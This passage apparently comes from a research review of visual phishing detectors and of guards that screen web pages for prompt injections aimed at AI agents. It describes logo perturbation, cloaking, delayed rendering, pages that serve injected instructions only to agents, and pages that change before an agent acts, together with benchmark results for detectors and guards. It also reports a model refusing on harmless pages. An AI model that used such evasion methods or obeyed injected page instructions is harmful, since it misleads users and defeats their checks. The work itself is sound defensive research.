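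A rough calculation shows why removing the logo can help an attacker even if the page then deceives fewer people. In the test with lookalike domains, Phishpedia missed 32% of unaltered pages. If such pages deceive 49% of the people who see them, the attacker succeeds about 16% of the time. Phishpedia missed 89% of pages without the logo. If these deceive 37% of people, the attacker succeeds about 33% of the time, twice as often. The 37% comes from pages with a mixture of changes, and pages without any logo may deceive fewer people. Removing the logo would still help the attacker unless that share fell below about 18%.

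Phishing pages without a logo might fool few people, since participants in the online study by Abdelnabi and colleagues trusted only 3% of dissimilar pages. The two studies addressed different questions about different pages, so neither shows how many victims an attacker loses by leaving out the logo. If the loss is large, it would help to explain why so few of the missed pages lacked one.

Participants also paid more attention to text than to images. Of their explanations for why a page seemed fraudulent, 38% mentioned its text and only 9% mentioned its images. People who spotted a page with typing errors usually pointed to the errors. They often recognised pages with other changes for unrelated reasons. For example, only 3 of 89 comments on pages with a new background mentioned the background. Attackers who misspell words to confuse software that reads text may therefore fool fewer people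 than those who alter images.

Contrary to their expectation, Yuan and colleagues found that people who often visit a company's website were slightly worse than others at noticing a fake, perhaps because familiarity made them overconfident. This counts against relying on regular customers to notice a changed logo.

The pages the researchers altered provide little direct evidence about visual detectors, because they were designed to evade a model that reads HTML. The pages from real attackers are more relevant, but there were only 28, imitating eight brands.

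Studies of altered logos suggest the same. Lee and colleagues showed 30 students pairs of logos for up to five seconds each. The students rated 66% of the pairs containing an original and an altered logo as similar or very similar, compared with 95% of identical pairs. They could therefore see some difference when the logos were side by side, but phishing victims don't normally get to make that comparison. The results of a larger study with 287 people seem similar, but they are hard to use because the paper describes its rating scale inconsistently.

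The 150 participants in the study by Hao and colleagues detected 59% of the phishing pages with redesigned logos. This is close to the 63% that Yuan and colleagues found for pages altered by real attackers, and not much better than guessing. A logo can apparently change enough to evade a detector and still look right to many people.

### Ad blockers had the same problem

Ad blocking developed in a similar way. Traditional ad blockers check web addresses and page code against lists, so websites and advertising networks keep changing both to avoid being blocked. Some developers therefore began to identify advertisements by their appearance, which they expected to be harder to disguise. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) examined whether these perceptual ad blockers would end the cycle of blocking and evasion.

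The researchers tested seven visual classifiers for detecting advertisements. Some search for the small logo that marks many advertisements, and others recognise the advertisement itself. One works on a screenshot of the whole page. The researchers built that one themselves because the system it was based on, planned by the company behind Adblock Plus, was unreleased. They evaded all seven classifiers with changes that people would hardly notice, with success rates between 95% and 100%. One of the seven used SIFT, the technique in PhishZoo, so these attacks also work on classifiers that are not neural networks.

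The test sets were small, with only 30 advertisements for the classifier that used full screenshots, but this hardly matters when the success rates were so close to 100%. Tramèr and colleagues argue that ad blockers face almost the worst possible conditions for an image classifier. An ad blocker runs on the user's computer, so an attacker can download a copy and take as long as they like to prepare the attack, while the ad blocker has to decide almost immediately. A phishing detector built into a browser would be in much the same position. A detector that runs on a company's servers is harder for attackers to study, so the milder results of Ji and colleagues are probably a better guide there.

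The researchers also caused false alarms on purpose. A website could include elements that blended into the background but triggered the ad blocker, then check whether they had disappeared. This would reveal which visitors were blocking ads.

More seriously, one user could make the ad blocker hide another user's post. In a demonstration based on Facebook, a malicious user posts a slightly altered picture. Because the classifier looks at the entire screenshot, the picture causes it to mark someone else's harmless post as an advertisement. The ad blocker then hides that post from everyone who uses the program. The attacker only needs to be able to upload a picture.

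Another attack exploited an ad blocker's permissions. Ad-Highlighter, an experimental ad blocker, could look for links to an advertising policy as a sign of an ad. An attacker on Facebook could use this feature to make the program send web requests of their choice from other people's browsers, which would have been impossible without the ad blocker.

Phishing detectors rarely face these problems, because a single attacker usually controls the whole phishing page and gains nothing from a false alarm. Web agents are closer to the ad blocker's situation, because they visit pages that combine content from many people, and a guard's false alarm can stop a user's task. If a screenshot contains one person's comment and another's product listing, the guard has to assess both at once, as the ad blocker did with the two posts.

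### What the defences achieved

One defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered images to a model's training data so that it learns to recognise them. Lee and colleagues replaced between 30% and 70% of their training logos with perturbed versions. This reduced the fooling ratio from above 80% to below 20% at a false alarm rate of one in a thousand.

The improvement held only against the old perturbations. A new attack trained against the improved models raised the fooling ratio to 90% for the model with the fewest altered logos in its training data and to 60% for the one with the most. Adversarial training made the attacker's work harder but did not make the models safe. However, this attacker had access to the improved models, which would be difficult to get if the defender kept them private.

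Ji and colleagues recommend training on visible changes as well, such as recoloured and resized logos. This seems promising, because a recoloured logo keeps its original shape, and recolouring reduced Phishpedia's detections by almost three-quarters. They did not measure how much this training would help.

They also recommend reading the text in logos, which PhishIntention already does. In one case, an attacker wrote Facebook's name in capitals and a different font. PhishIntention matched this logo with a similarity of 0.92, but Phishpedia's score was 0.78, below the threshold of 0.83.

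The overall results do not show that reading text protects a detector against altered text. Changing the capitalisation reduced PhishIntention's detections by 54% and Phishpedia's by 47%, while changing the font reduced them by 45% and 49% respectively. PhishIntention coped much better with recolouring, losing 48% of its detections compared with Phishpedia's 74%. However, its other checks make the two programs hard to compare. Attackers can also target text recognition itself. Tramèr and colleagues evaded a text reader in every attempt, and blurring and cropping seem to have confused the one in the commercial detector.

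Developers can also counter perturbations by denoising the screenshot, for example by blurring it slightly before the networks analyse it. Roh and colleagues found that this lowered the success rate of their attacks while preserving the detectors' performance on unaltered pages. Too much blurring would presumably make detection worse, since Phishpedia's detection rate fell by more than half when Ji and colleagues tested it on visibly blurred logos. Denoising would also do little against a logo with a new font or colour, because smoothing can't remove such a large change.

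Roh and colleagues noticed that their attacks failed more often on logos with simple text and little decoration. Companies could redesign their logos to be harder to tamper with, but few are likely to do so, and attackers could keep using the old ones.

None of these measures helps when the logo is missing. *A Computer Vision Approach to Visual Fraud Detection in Phishing Websites* notes that a generic login form without a logo gives a visual model very little evidence. A detector then has to use signs that don't depend on recognising a brand, as DynaPhish does when it submits invented credentials.

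## Evasion by controlling what the detector sees

An attacker who removes a logo to evade a detector also removes it for victims, and may fool fewer of them. Attackers can avoid this by hiding the logo only from the detector. This is possible because a visual detector classifies a page from a single capture, made by one visitor at one moment.

The attacker controls what a web address displays to each visitor and when, so the page the detector judges can differ from the page the victim sees. Cloaking shows different pages to different visitors, while delayed rendering holds back the logo or another important element until the detector has taken its screenshot.

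Better image recognition doesn't help in either case. Divakaran and Oest suggest using screenshots to detect phishing pages that scripts assemble in the browser, since a screenshot shows the finished page. This works only if, by the time of the capture, the script has assembled the same page for the detector as for the victim.

### Turning crawlers away

A website can recognise an unwanted visitor from the request, which reveals the visitor's network address and usually their browser and the page they came from. Doupé's *Wild Wild Phish* describes a study of 1,800 phishing kits that found 2,300 server configuration files, which attackers used heavily to block security organisations.

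*PhishFarm* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2019) measured how well this works against browser blocklists. With PayPal's permission, the researchers set up 2,380 harmless imitations of phishing sites that used its branding, each on a new domain. Some sites were open to everyone. The others used filters modelled on those in real phishing kits, such as showing the phishing page only to phones or only to visitors from the United States. The researchers then reported the sites to anti-phishing organisations and recorded whether and when browsers blocked them.

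Doupé, who worked on the study, gives these results for the main test of 1,980 sites in July 2018:

| | Without cloaking | With cloaking |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that crawlers successfully loaded | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| Sites that any browser blocked | 49.4% | 23.0% |
| Average time until blocking | 126 minutes | 238 minutes |

Cloaking more than halved the blocklists' coverage and nearly doubled their delay. Fewer successful crawls don't seem to explain the whole drop in coverage. Browsers blocked 23% of the cloaked sites, but they would have blocked about 31% if a successfully loaded site had been equally likely to end up on a blocklist with or without cloaking. Perhaps some crawlers got through, but not the ones that mattered for blocking.

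How well cloaking worked depended on where each organisation's crawlers appeared to come from. Google Safe Browsing never blocked the sites that opened only for American visitors, and no browser blocked the ones that opened only on phones. Separately, phone browsers at the time often showed no phishing warnings at all. Oest and colleagues report that anti-phishing organisations improved their handling of phones and several kinds of cloaking after learning of the results, so these gaps are probably smaller now. The test also used only one brand. Still, browsers missed half of the uncloaked sites, even though the researchers had reported them all.

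### Cloaking inside the browser

Attackers can also filter visitors with a script that runs in the browser and decides which page to display. In *CrawlPhish*, Zhang, Oest and colleagues (2021) looked for such scripts on 112,005 reported phishing sites collected over 14 months in 2018 and 2019. Their program forced each script to run every branch, whatever the result of the script's own tests, and took screenshots of the outcomes. If one branch led to a login form and another to a harmless page, the site was cloaking.

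The program found cloaking on 31.3% of the sites, and the share rose from 23.3% in 2018 to 33.7% in 2019. The true share of phishing sites that cloaked was probably higher, because the study left out server-side filtering and could include only sites that someone had already reported.

The share of cloaked sites that waited for the visitor to do something, such as click a button, close a message or move the mouse, rose from 40% in 2018 to 61% in 2019. Zhang and colleagues think attackers made this change because human behaviour is harder for crawlers to imitate than a browser's settings. Another 19.8% of the cloaked sites, or about 6% of all the phishing sites in the study, used timing, either loading slowly or showing the phishing page only at certain times.

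The researchers tested the effect on browsers with 150 imitation phishing sites that used three methods requiring interaction. They reported the sites to the main anti-phishing organisations and watched for seven days. Chrome and Opera blocked none of them. Microsoft Edge blocked 21, but only because it misclassified their scrambled scripts as malware. Browsers had blocked about half of the uncloaked sites in the PhishFarm test.

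Cloaking is less useful to an attacker if it also keeps victims out, so the researchers tested the three methods on 879 people. Everybody could see the page that waited for mouse movement, and 98% got past a fake CAPTCHA, but only 43% could see the page that asked for permission to send notifications. An attacker who uses either of the first two methods therefore loses almost no victims. Visible changes to a page, by contrast, made people noticeably more likely to recognise it as phishing.

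More recent figures are scarce. The share of sites that blocked an automated browser in the small *TraceScope* sample can't be compared with the 33.7%, because it classifies sites by which visitors they blocked rather than by the method they used. APWG's *Phish Farm Block List Latency Monitoring* proposes continuously measuring blocklist delays, partly because evasion methods that a few gangs use can spread quickly.

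### Loading the logo late

A detector that passes for an ordinary visitor can still take its screenshot too early. In their 2026 study of delayed rendering, Yuan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on visual phishing detection and found that only three state how long the detector waits before the capture, which is about 2 seconds in each case. Some of the other papers mention that attackers might interfere with how a page loads, but none tested this.

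The researchers contrast those 2 seconds with an average loading time of 7.2 seconds. This probably overstates the problem for ordinary pages, because the 7.2 seconds comes from a study of Hungarian government websites. The researchers' own measurements of the genuine sites of ten well-known brands averaged about one second. But an attacker can make a phishing page load as slowly as they like.

For their main test, Yuan and colleagues started with 991 recent phishing pages. PhishIntention detected only 125 of them, and 24 of those loaded properly when the researchers ran them on their own server. They made the logos on these 24 pages appear gradually from top to bottom, then gave four detectors the screenshots from each stage. These are the detection rates:

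| Share of the logo visible | PhishIntention | Phishpedia | PhishLLM | VisualPhishNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 71% | 92% | 63% |
| Three-quarters | 71% | 50% | 75% | 71% |
| Half | 8% | 13% | 67% | 75% |
| A quarter | 0% | 4% | 21% | 75% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 4% | 71% |

PhishIntention's detection rate starts at 100% because the researchers selected pages that it detects. The paper reports PhishLLM's lowest detection rate as about 30%, but its detailed results show 21% with a quarter of the logo visible and 4% with none of it visible. The 30% figure seems to come from subtracting PhishLLM's 71-point drop from 100% instead of from its starting rate of 92%.

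The result follows from how the detectors work, so it supports a firmer conclusion than twenty-four pages normally would. Phishpedia and PhishIntention treat a page as harmless if they recognise no brand on it. Permanently removing the logo had a similar effect in tests by Ji and colleagues, but in this attack the victim still sees the logo.

This difference could help an attacker a lot. In the earlier rough calculation, an attacker who removed the logo succeeded about 33% of the time. If the detector misses every page and the finished page deceives people as often as ordinary phishing pages did, the attacker succeeds about 49% of the time. This assumes that slow loading does not make people suspicious.

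Logos that started out blurred and then sharpened were less effective at evading detection. With the strongest blur, PhishIntention missed 63% of the pages and Phishpedia missed 71%. Large logos stayed recognisable even when blurred.

### The exception that was partly an accident

VisualPhishNet, which compares whole pages, detected slightly more phishing pages when the logo was missing. In one such case, traced by Yuan and colleagues, a fake Outlook page with its logo was closest to a listed page of the bank RBC, but not close enough to raise an alarm. Without the logo, the page was closer to PayPal's login page, and the distance fell below the threshold. VisualPhishNet flagged the page correctly but for the wrong reason, much as it and other detectors had done in the tests by Ji and colleagues.

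An attacker can delay background images as well as the logo. Ten of the 24 pages had background images, and VisualPhishNet missed six of those ten when neither the logo nor the background had appeared. Whole-page comparison therefore seems more resistant to delayed rendering than logo recognition, but ten pages are too few to estimate by how much. VisualPhishNet also missed more than a third of the unaltered pages.

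It is harder to tell whether detectors in everyday use have the same weakness. The researchers opened their altered pages in Google Chrome, which has its own phishing detector, and saw no warnings. This is weak evidence, because they do not report whether Chrome would have warned about the same pages without the delay. They also noticed that, of the 100 pages that confused a commercial detector in 2022, several had only partly loaded when the detector captured them. Some attackers may have intended this, but a slow connection would look the same.

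### Whether people notice the delay

Yuan and colleagues showed videos of loading pages to 247 people in the United States. In the first part of the study, which did not mention phishing, participants compared pages that loaded in about a second with slower versions of the same pages, and rated 73% of the pairs as similar or identical.

In the second part, the researchers told participants that phishing sites may tamper with how they load. Each participant then rated 25 videos. Participants said they would trust or somewhat trust the page in about 70% of cases. Trust ranged from 57% to 83%, and was lowest for the slowest pages on which both the logo and the background appeared late.

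The warning may have lowered the 70% figure, since it should have made people more suspicious than usual. However, the figure may also have been inflated because participants rated how much they would trust a well-known website that loaded this way, rather than deciding whether the page was genuine. Every page in this part was slow, so there is no rating of a normal page for comparison. The study is fairly good evidence that slow loading alone does not alarm most people, but it does not measure how many would have typed in a password.

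### Taking more than one screenshot

The obvious defence is to wait longer before taking the screenshot. This would slow down crawlers that have to check many new sites, and an attacker who learned the new waiting time could delay the logo further. Developers could also search a page's code for scripts that slow its loading, but there are too many ways to write such a script to list.

Yuan and colleagues instead built a browser extension that takes several screenshots while a page loads. If a later screenshot contains a logo that an earlier one lacked, the extension warns the user that the page may be phishing. It flagged 23 of the 24 altered pages. On the remaining page, a component borrowed from PhishIntention crashed.

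Since the extension runs in the user's own browser, it captures the page the user sees, so a site cannot use cloaking to show it a different page. An attacker could still wait until the extension has taken its last screenshot before changing the page. False alarms may be a bigger problem, because many genuine pages load their logos after the text and others have images that change. The researchers expect some false alarms and let users exempt sites they trust, but they did not test the extension on harmless pages.

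### Pages that treat agents differently

Web agents often identify themselves to a site by name, which makes cloaking easy. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how a site could use cloaking to send injected instructions only to agents and the standard page to other visitors. The attack may go unnoticed because an agent's user usually sees only what the agent reports, whereas a person who clicks on a cloaked search result can see that something is wrong.

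In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) measured how often websites treat agents differently. They requested pages from 4,705 popular sites, once as an ordinary browser and again under the names of AI systems, changing nothing else. When they used the name of ChatGPT's page fetcher, 74% of sites returned the same page as they did to the browser, 21% refused the request and 5% returned an altered page.

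Most of this was not the kind of cloaking that phishing sites use. Many sites seem to have refused the visitor because it could not prove it was the agent it claimed to be. When the researchers tried 180 pages that had refused their imitation of Anthropic's fetcher, the real fetcher received 77% of them. Sites also sent altered pages to a made-up bot in 2.9% of cases, and much of the alteration was therefore a response to automated visitors in general.

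A manual search found only four sites that wrote text for AI systems and withheld it from people. Two served documentation written for coding agents, and a third added a preamble for AI readers. The fourth, a large news publisher, added a bank's sponsored text to the pages it sent to AI systems, but not to those it sent to browsers or Google's search crawler. None of the four appears to have been trying to hijack an agent.

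This is reassuring about popular websites, but attackers are more likely to use their own sites. The study compared only text, so it would have missed an instruction inside an image, the form that matters most for agents that read screenshots. It also could not show how sites treat agents that do not announce themselves.

Altered pages changed the answers models gave users. Six models answered questions from both versions of a page. When the agent's version was missing part of the text, the share of pages where the two answers differed in important ways was 61 to 78 percentage points higher than when both versions came from ordinary browser visits.

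Chen and colleagues recommend that services fetch a second copy of each page as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy. Comparing visits is also an old defence against cloaking by phishing sites. However, pages change between visits anyway. A simple comparison flagged 7.2% of sites even when both visits came from the same kind of browser, almost as many as it flagged for the AI names. The researchers made extra browser visits to measure how much each page varied by itself, which reduced false alarms to 0.9% of sites. The method still found 97% of the changes they had planted on test pages. The full procedure takes about a minute per page, so it suits occasional audits better than live browsing.

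Nobody seems to have published a test of a guard against cloaking or delayed rendering. A guard's exposure should depend on where its capture comes from. If the guard fetches the page separately, a site can show it a harmless version, as it can with a phishing crawler. A guard that reads the agent's own capture, as in *WebAgentGuard*, receives whatever the agent receives. Delaying an instruction until after that capture would not help the attacker either, because an agent that works from screenshots would not see it, whereas a person who kept looking at the page as it loaded would.

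### Pages that change before the agent acts

Even when an agent and guard share a capture, the agent acts on the live page, which can change during the several seconds the model needs to choose an action. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The click may land on something that was not there when the agent chose where to click.

This can happen without an attacker. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can slide over the article link after the agent has decided to click on it. They tested ten open-source agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. Depending on the case, an element moved, a new element covered it, a price or another value changed, or a time limit expired.

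Seven of the ten agents failed in all 14 cases, including every agent that relied on screenshots alone. The other three, which select elements in the page's code instead of clicking on coordinates, handled the five layout changes. They failed in the other nine cases, because selecting the correct "buy" button does not help if the price has gone up since the agent read it.

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time between the screenshot and the action for an agent that controls a whole desktop. Over ten tasks, this gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from about 3 to 13 seconds.

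Both studies propose checking the page again just before the action. Jiang and colleagues built a program that records changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model is computing its next action. If the program detects any, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They added it to an agent that had failed in all 14 cases, and the agent made none of the mistakes in ten runs of each case. Telling the model to be careful about page updates had no effect.

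This check left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last look and the action, or 2% of the average gap that Xu measured. It added less than 0.05 seconds per step. The likely drawback is again false alarms. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, can also stop the agent, but they measured only the prevented mistakes and the added time. On a page that changes constantly, the agent might get little done.

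Xu compared screenshots instead, along with the list of open windows. This caught all 180 attacks in which something on the screen changed, with no false alarms. It caught almost none of the attacks that changed what a click would do without changing any pixels. A check based on screenshots alone therefore cannot confirm that a button still does what it did a few seconds earlier. In these attacks, the attacker was already running a program on the user's computer, which is a much stronger position than owning a website. However, the owner of a page can also change what its buttons do.

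Neither study tested a guard, and a guard may not be the right tool for this problem. Guards look for injected instructions, but a page that swaps one button for another doesn't need to contain any. Even a guard that judged the screenshot correctly would have approved a page that had changed by the time the agent clicked.

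## How guards screen pages and what they catch

The easiest guard to build is a general-purpose model prompted to check whether a page contains an injected instruction. Developers can also train a small classifier for the job, or write a program that measures simple properties of the screenshot and searches its text for suspicious phrases. Each approach catches many attacks that state their instructions openly, but attacks without such wording often get through. Most guards also flag harmless pages too often for an agent that must visit many pages to finish a task.

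### Asking a general model

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu and colleagues tested twelve detectors on six published attacks. Their best single detector for images was GPT-4o, with a short prompt that asked whether the image contained an injection and accepted only a yes-or-no answer. These are its detection rates on screenshots:

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| VPI | Adds a pop-up, email or message | 93.8% |
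| WASP | Posts a comment or issue on the site | 92.9% |
| EIA | Adds an element such as a form field | 77.6% |
| Pop-up | Adds a pop-up | 75.5% |
| VWA-Adv | Perturbs a product picture | 0% |
| WebInject | Perturbs the pixels of the page | 0% |

GPT-4o wrongly flagged only 2 of the 722 harmless screenshots.

In the first four attacks, the injected text appears in the screenshot. The other two use pixel-level perturbations aimed at the models inside the agent, so the picture can look normal to a different model such as GPT-4o. An older defence against perturbations alters the image slightly in several ways and checks whether a model's description changes. It did no better, flagging about 7% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless screenshots. As with phishing detectors, though, perturbations require a lot from the attacker. WebInject requires full access to the agent's model, so a guard that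 misses it may still be useful against attackers without that access.

Models other than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, have since detected WebInject when told what to look for. In *MPIDetector*, Li and Li (2026) gave three models a prompt that described the attack's visual traces and included a few worked examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 99.8% of the 500 WebInject screenshots, Doubao-seed-1.6-flash 83.4% and Qwen3-VL-32B 67.0%. With a general prompt about malicious images, the rates were 66.2%, 11.8% and 10.2%, respectively. These models can evidently detect the perturbation, but a prompt that describes one known attack may not help against a new one.

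Li and Li report no false alarms in this test, but the 500 harmless images came from a set of mostly yoga photographs and included no clean versions of the attacked webpages. A model could have scored perfectly by flagging everything that looked like a webpage. In their text test, which had more realistic harmless examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 30 of the 120 harmless examples.

### Newer models find more and flag more

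The largest recent test is in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Perplexity and two universities. It tested sixteen models on 18,350 pages, half of which contained an injected instruction. The models received the pages as HTML, Markdown and accessibility trees. The table shows some of the HTML results, with detection rates calculated from the reported accuracy, F1 and false alarm rates.

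| Model | Detection rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 25.3% | 88.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.1% | 22.7% | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 21.0% | 89.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% | 91.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% | 86.5 |

Most of these models find nearly every injection but flag between one in seven and one in four harmless pages. Opus 5.5 raises far fewer false alarms but misses about a fifth of the injections.

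False alarms depend on both the pages and the prompt, so GPT-4o's two in 722 don't show that it was the more careful model. The harmless pages in BrowseSafe++ are copies of attacked pages with only the injection removed, and the pages were collected because something on them had looked suspicious. While building the benchmark, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to check that the copies were harmless, but when Sonnet 5 was later given the detection prompt, it flagged a quarter of them.

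Claude Fable 5.1 had a different problem because it sometimes refused to answer. When given HTML, it refused on 42% of the attacked pages and 18% of the harmless ones. Its false alarm rate is 6.5% if refusals are left out and 23.6% if they count as alarms. The second figure seems more relevant for a guard, because the agent needs an answer before it can continue.

The frontier models in BrowseSafe++ received only text. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested slightly older models on both the HTML and a screenshot of each page, and some injections appeared only in the screenshot. GPT-5.4 detected 92.1% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 5.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 96.2% with a rate of 6.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 97.4% with a rate of 16.5%. The false alarm rates are calculated from the reported accuracy.

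On a second set of pages, built from a pop-up attack, all three models detected more than 99% of the attacks. The false alarm rates changed to 1.8% for GPT-5.4, 17.4% for Gemini and 0.4% for Claude, which had by far the most false alarms on the first set and the fewest on this one. A guard's false alarm rate on one set of pages is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave on other websites, as was also true of Phishpedia.

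### Training on pairs of pages

A classifier trained on attacked and harmless pages may learn to tell them apart by something other than the attack. If most of the attacked pages are forums and most of the harmless ones are shops, it can do well by recognising forums. DeltaPhish may have had this problem with login forms.

Chen and colleagues tried to prevent it with pairs. Each attacked page in BrowseSafe++ has a control, which is the same page without the injection. They used 29,500 pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, which consists of two classifiers with 0.8 billion parameters each, small by current standards. One reads a text view and the other reads a screenshot of the full page. Both produce a score f(x) for page x, and a higher score means that an injection is more likely. For an attacked page x⁺ and its control x⁻, training minimises

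L = ½[BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong classification. It equals ln(1 + e^(−f)) for an attacked page and ln(1 + e^f) for a control, so it is small when the attacked page scores high and the control scores low. The last term compares the two pages directly. Softplus(z) is ln(1 + e^z), which is close to zero when z is well below zero and grows when z is positive. The penalty therefore shrinks once the attacked page outscores its control by more than the margin m. The weight λ sets how much this comparison counts. For screenshots, both m and λ are 0.5.

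Here are three possible results for one pair:

| What the classifier does | f(x⁺) | f(x⁻) | Classification term | Comparison term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises only the topic | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 1.18 |
| Ranks the pages correctly but scores both above zero | 2 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| Separates the pages clearly | 2 | −2 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

A classifier that recognises only a page's topic must give both pages the same score, so its loss can't fall below 1.18. A classifier can achieve a lower loss only by responding to the injection.

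For screenshots, the classifier scores a thumbnail of the whole page and a series of overlapping strips, then uses the highest score. Harmless strips therefore don't lower the score of a long page that contains a short injection. But each additional strip adds another chance of a false alarm. Liu and colleagues calculated a similar effect for text. Their combined text detectors wrongly flagged 2.48% of harmless comments and issue reports, and the average page contained 6.7 of these. If the errors are independent, the detectors would flag about 15.5% of harmless pages.

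BrowseSafe-Guard reached an F1 of 93.32 on screenshots and flagged 6.08% of the harmless pages. These figures imply that it detected about 93% of the attacks. The best general model in that comparison, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had an F1 of 78.70. It detected about 83% of the attacks and flagged 28% of the harmless pages.

Training probably helps less than this lead of almost 15 points suggests. Chen and colleagues compared the screenshot classifier with only four general models, all small: Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen3-VL 30B. On text, Flash-Lite's best F1 was 83.2 and GPT-6 Astra's was 91.6, so a frontier model might also have come much closer to the classifier on screenshots. The general models also received a prompt written for HTML and not adapted for images.

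The cost advantage is much clearer. The text classifier costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models. The screenshot classifier takes about 0.18 seconds per page.

A stricter threshold for the text classifier on Markdown lowered the false alarm rate from 7.4% to 0.9%, but it also lowered the detection rate from about 94% to 84%. Chen and colleagues report no results with a stricter threshold for screenshots.

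### How the BrowseSafe++ pages were chosen

Most of the injections in BrowseSafe++ come from live websites, which is a major improvement on invented examples. However, Chen and colleagues could include only injections that software had already detected. They started with 1.15 million pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's own classifier had flagged about 603,000 of these pages, and the rest matched one of 25 text patterns.

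Three general models then voted twice on each page, and the researchers kept the page if at least four of the six votes found an injection. Only 58,036 pages passed. The benchmark therefore excludes injections that both the deployed classifier and the text patterns missed, as well as those that most of the models failed to recognise. GPT-5.5 was one of the three models, so its high detection rate in the later test partly reflects this selection. Phishing datasets built from reported addresses similarly leave out pages that nobody recognised as phishing.

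Based on these numbers, the deployed classifier also appears to have raised many false alarms. Even if it had flagged every confirmed page, only about a tenth of its alarms would have been correct. This is a rough estimate, because the vote may have rejected some real injections and the classifier may have been only a first filter.

Language models then rewrote the pages to remove private information, replacing names and prose but leaving the injection unchanged. The injection is therefore the main passage on an attacked page that the models did not write. A trained classifier could learn to detect this difference in style, which would not exist on real websites. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection also shares no language with the page, usually because the injection is in English and the page isn't. That mismatch occurs on real pages, but it is another clue that doesn't depend on the injection's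 instructions.

Finally, the injection had to appear in all four views of the page, including the screenshot. If it did not, the researchers moved it and tried again, and dropped the pair after three failures. This rule makes the views comparable but the sample unlike the wider web, because hardly any injections in the survey by Khodayari and colleagues were visible on the page. The labels in BrowseSafe++ are also hard to reconcile with the rule. About 3,250 pairs still list the injection's location as an HTML comment, hidden text or another part of the page that a screenshot does not normally show.

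BrowseSafe-Guard's results thus apply to visible injections of kinds that existing tools can recognise, on pages prepared in the same way as its training data. Its results may be worse on other injections or pages, since its predecessor, BrowseSafe, detected only 19.4% of the attacks in the test by Cao and colleagues. BrowseSafe takes only text as input, so it could not have detected injections that appeared only in the screenshot, but these probably account for just some of the attacks it missed.

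### Trained guards on unfamiliar pages

WebAgentGuard performed well on pages like those it was trained on. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 generate webpages on 164 topics in 230 design styles, then inserted instructions into copies of them. The larger version of their guard detected 98.4% of the attacks in the test set and flagged none of the 500 harmless pages.

This guard raised no false alarms on 500 generated pages. But when Cao and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, ran it alongside an agent on 802 harmless tasks, it raised a false alarm on 13.1% of the 7,605 steps. The result on generated pages was not good evidence of how the guard would perform on pages an agent visits during actual tasks.

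Cao and colleagues built their own guard, WARD, with this problem in mind. They collected pages from hundreds of popular websites and added both malicious and harmless messages in the same kinds of places, such as banners, pop-ups and comments, so a new banner alone is not a sign of an attack. The training set has about 177,000 examples. For each one, WARD learns to give a verdict, the location of the injection, the attacker's goal and a written explanation.

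The version with 2 billion parameters detected 99.7% of the attacks in the researchers' own test, with a false alarm rate of about 1.3%. It detected every attack in four other collections and flagged only 0.25% of steps in the 802 harmless tasks. These are the best published figures for a guard that reads screenshots, though the tasks covered only six kinds of website.

An independent test gave less favourable results. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used pop-ups that make ordinary requests, such as signing in, completing a security check or allowing notifications. The harm comes from clicking the button, which leads to a fake login form, a page that requests permissions or a malicious download. The screenshot does not show where the button leads.

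| Guard | Successful attacks, browser agent | Successful attacks, screenshot-only agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| Image classifier from WAInjectBench | 89.3% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 24.3% |

WARD made almost no difference, and the classifier from WAInjectBench raised no alarms. But several defences in the same study reduced the success rate to nearly zero against older pop-ups that openly state the malicious task. Liu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in text, where detectors largely failed on attacks that contained no explicit instruction, such as a false statement about a product's price.

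Zhang and colleagues then trained WARD on their pop-ups. The retrained guard stopped every attack, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups of the same design rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot-only agent and to 76.7% for the browser agent. On harmless pop-ups from another collection, the rate rose from zero to more than 40%. The guard had apparently learned to flag pop-ups, the kind of shortcut that paired pages are meant to prevent.

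### Measuring the image and reading its text

SnapGuard was the only guard in the table to stop most of these attacks, and it does not use a large model. *SnapGuard* describes two tests, one on the image and one on the text in it. The image test measures how unevenly sharp edges are distributed over the screenshot:

φ(x) = E[‖∇xᵢⱼ‖²] − (E[‖∇xᵢⱼ‖])²

The program first converts the screenshot x to greyscale. The gradient ∇xᵢⱼ describes how quickly the brightness changes around the pixel in row i and column j, so its length ‖∇xᵢⱼ‖ is large at the edge of a letter and zero on a plain background. E is the average over all pixels, and the formula is the variance of the gradient lengths.

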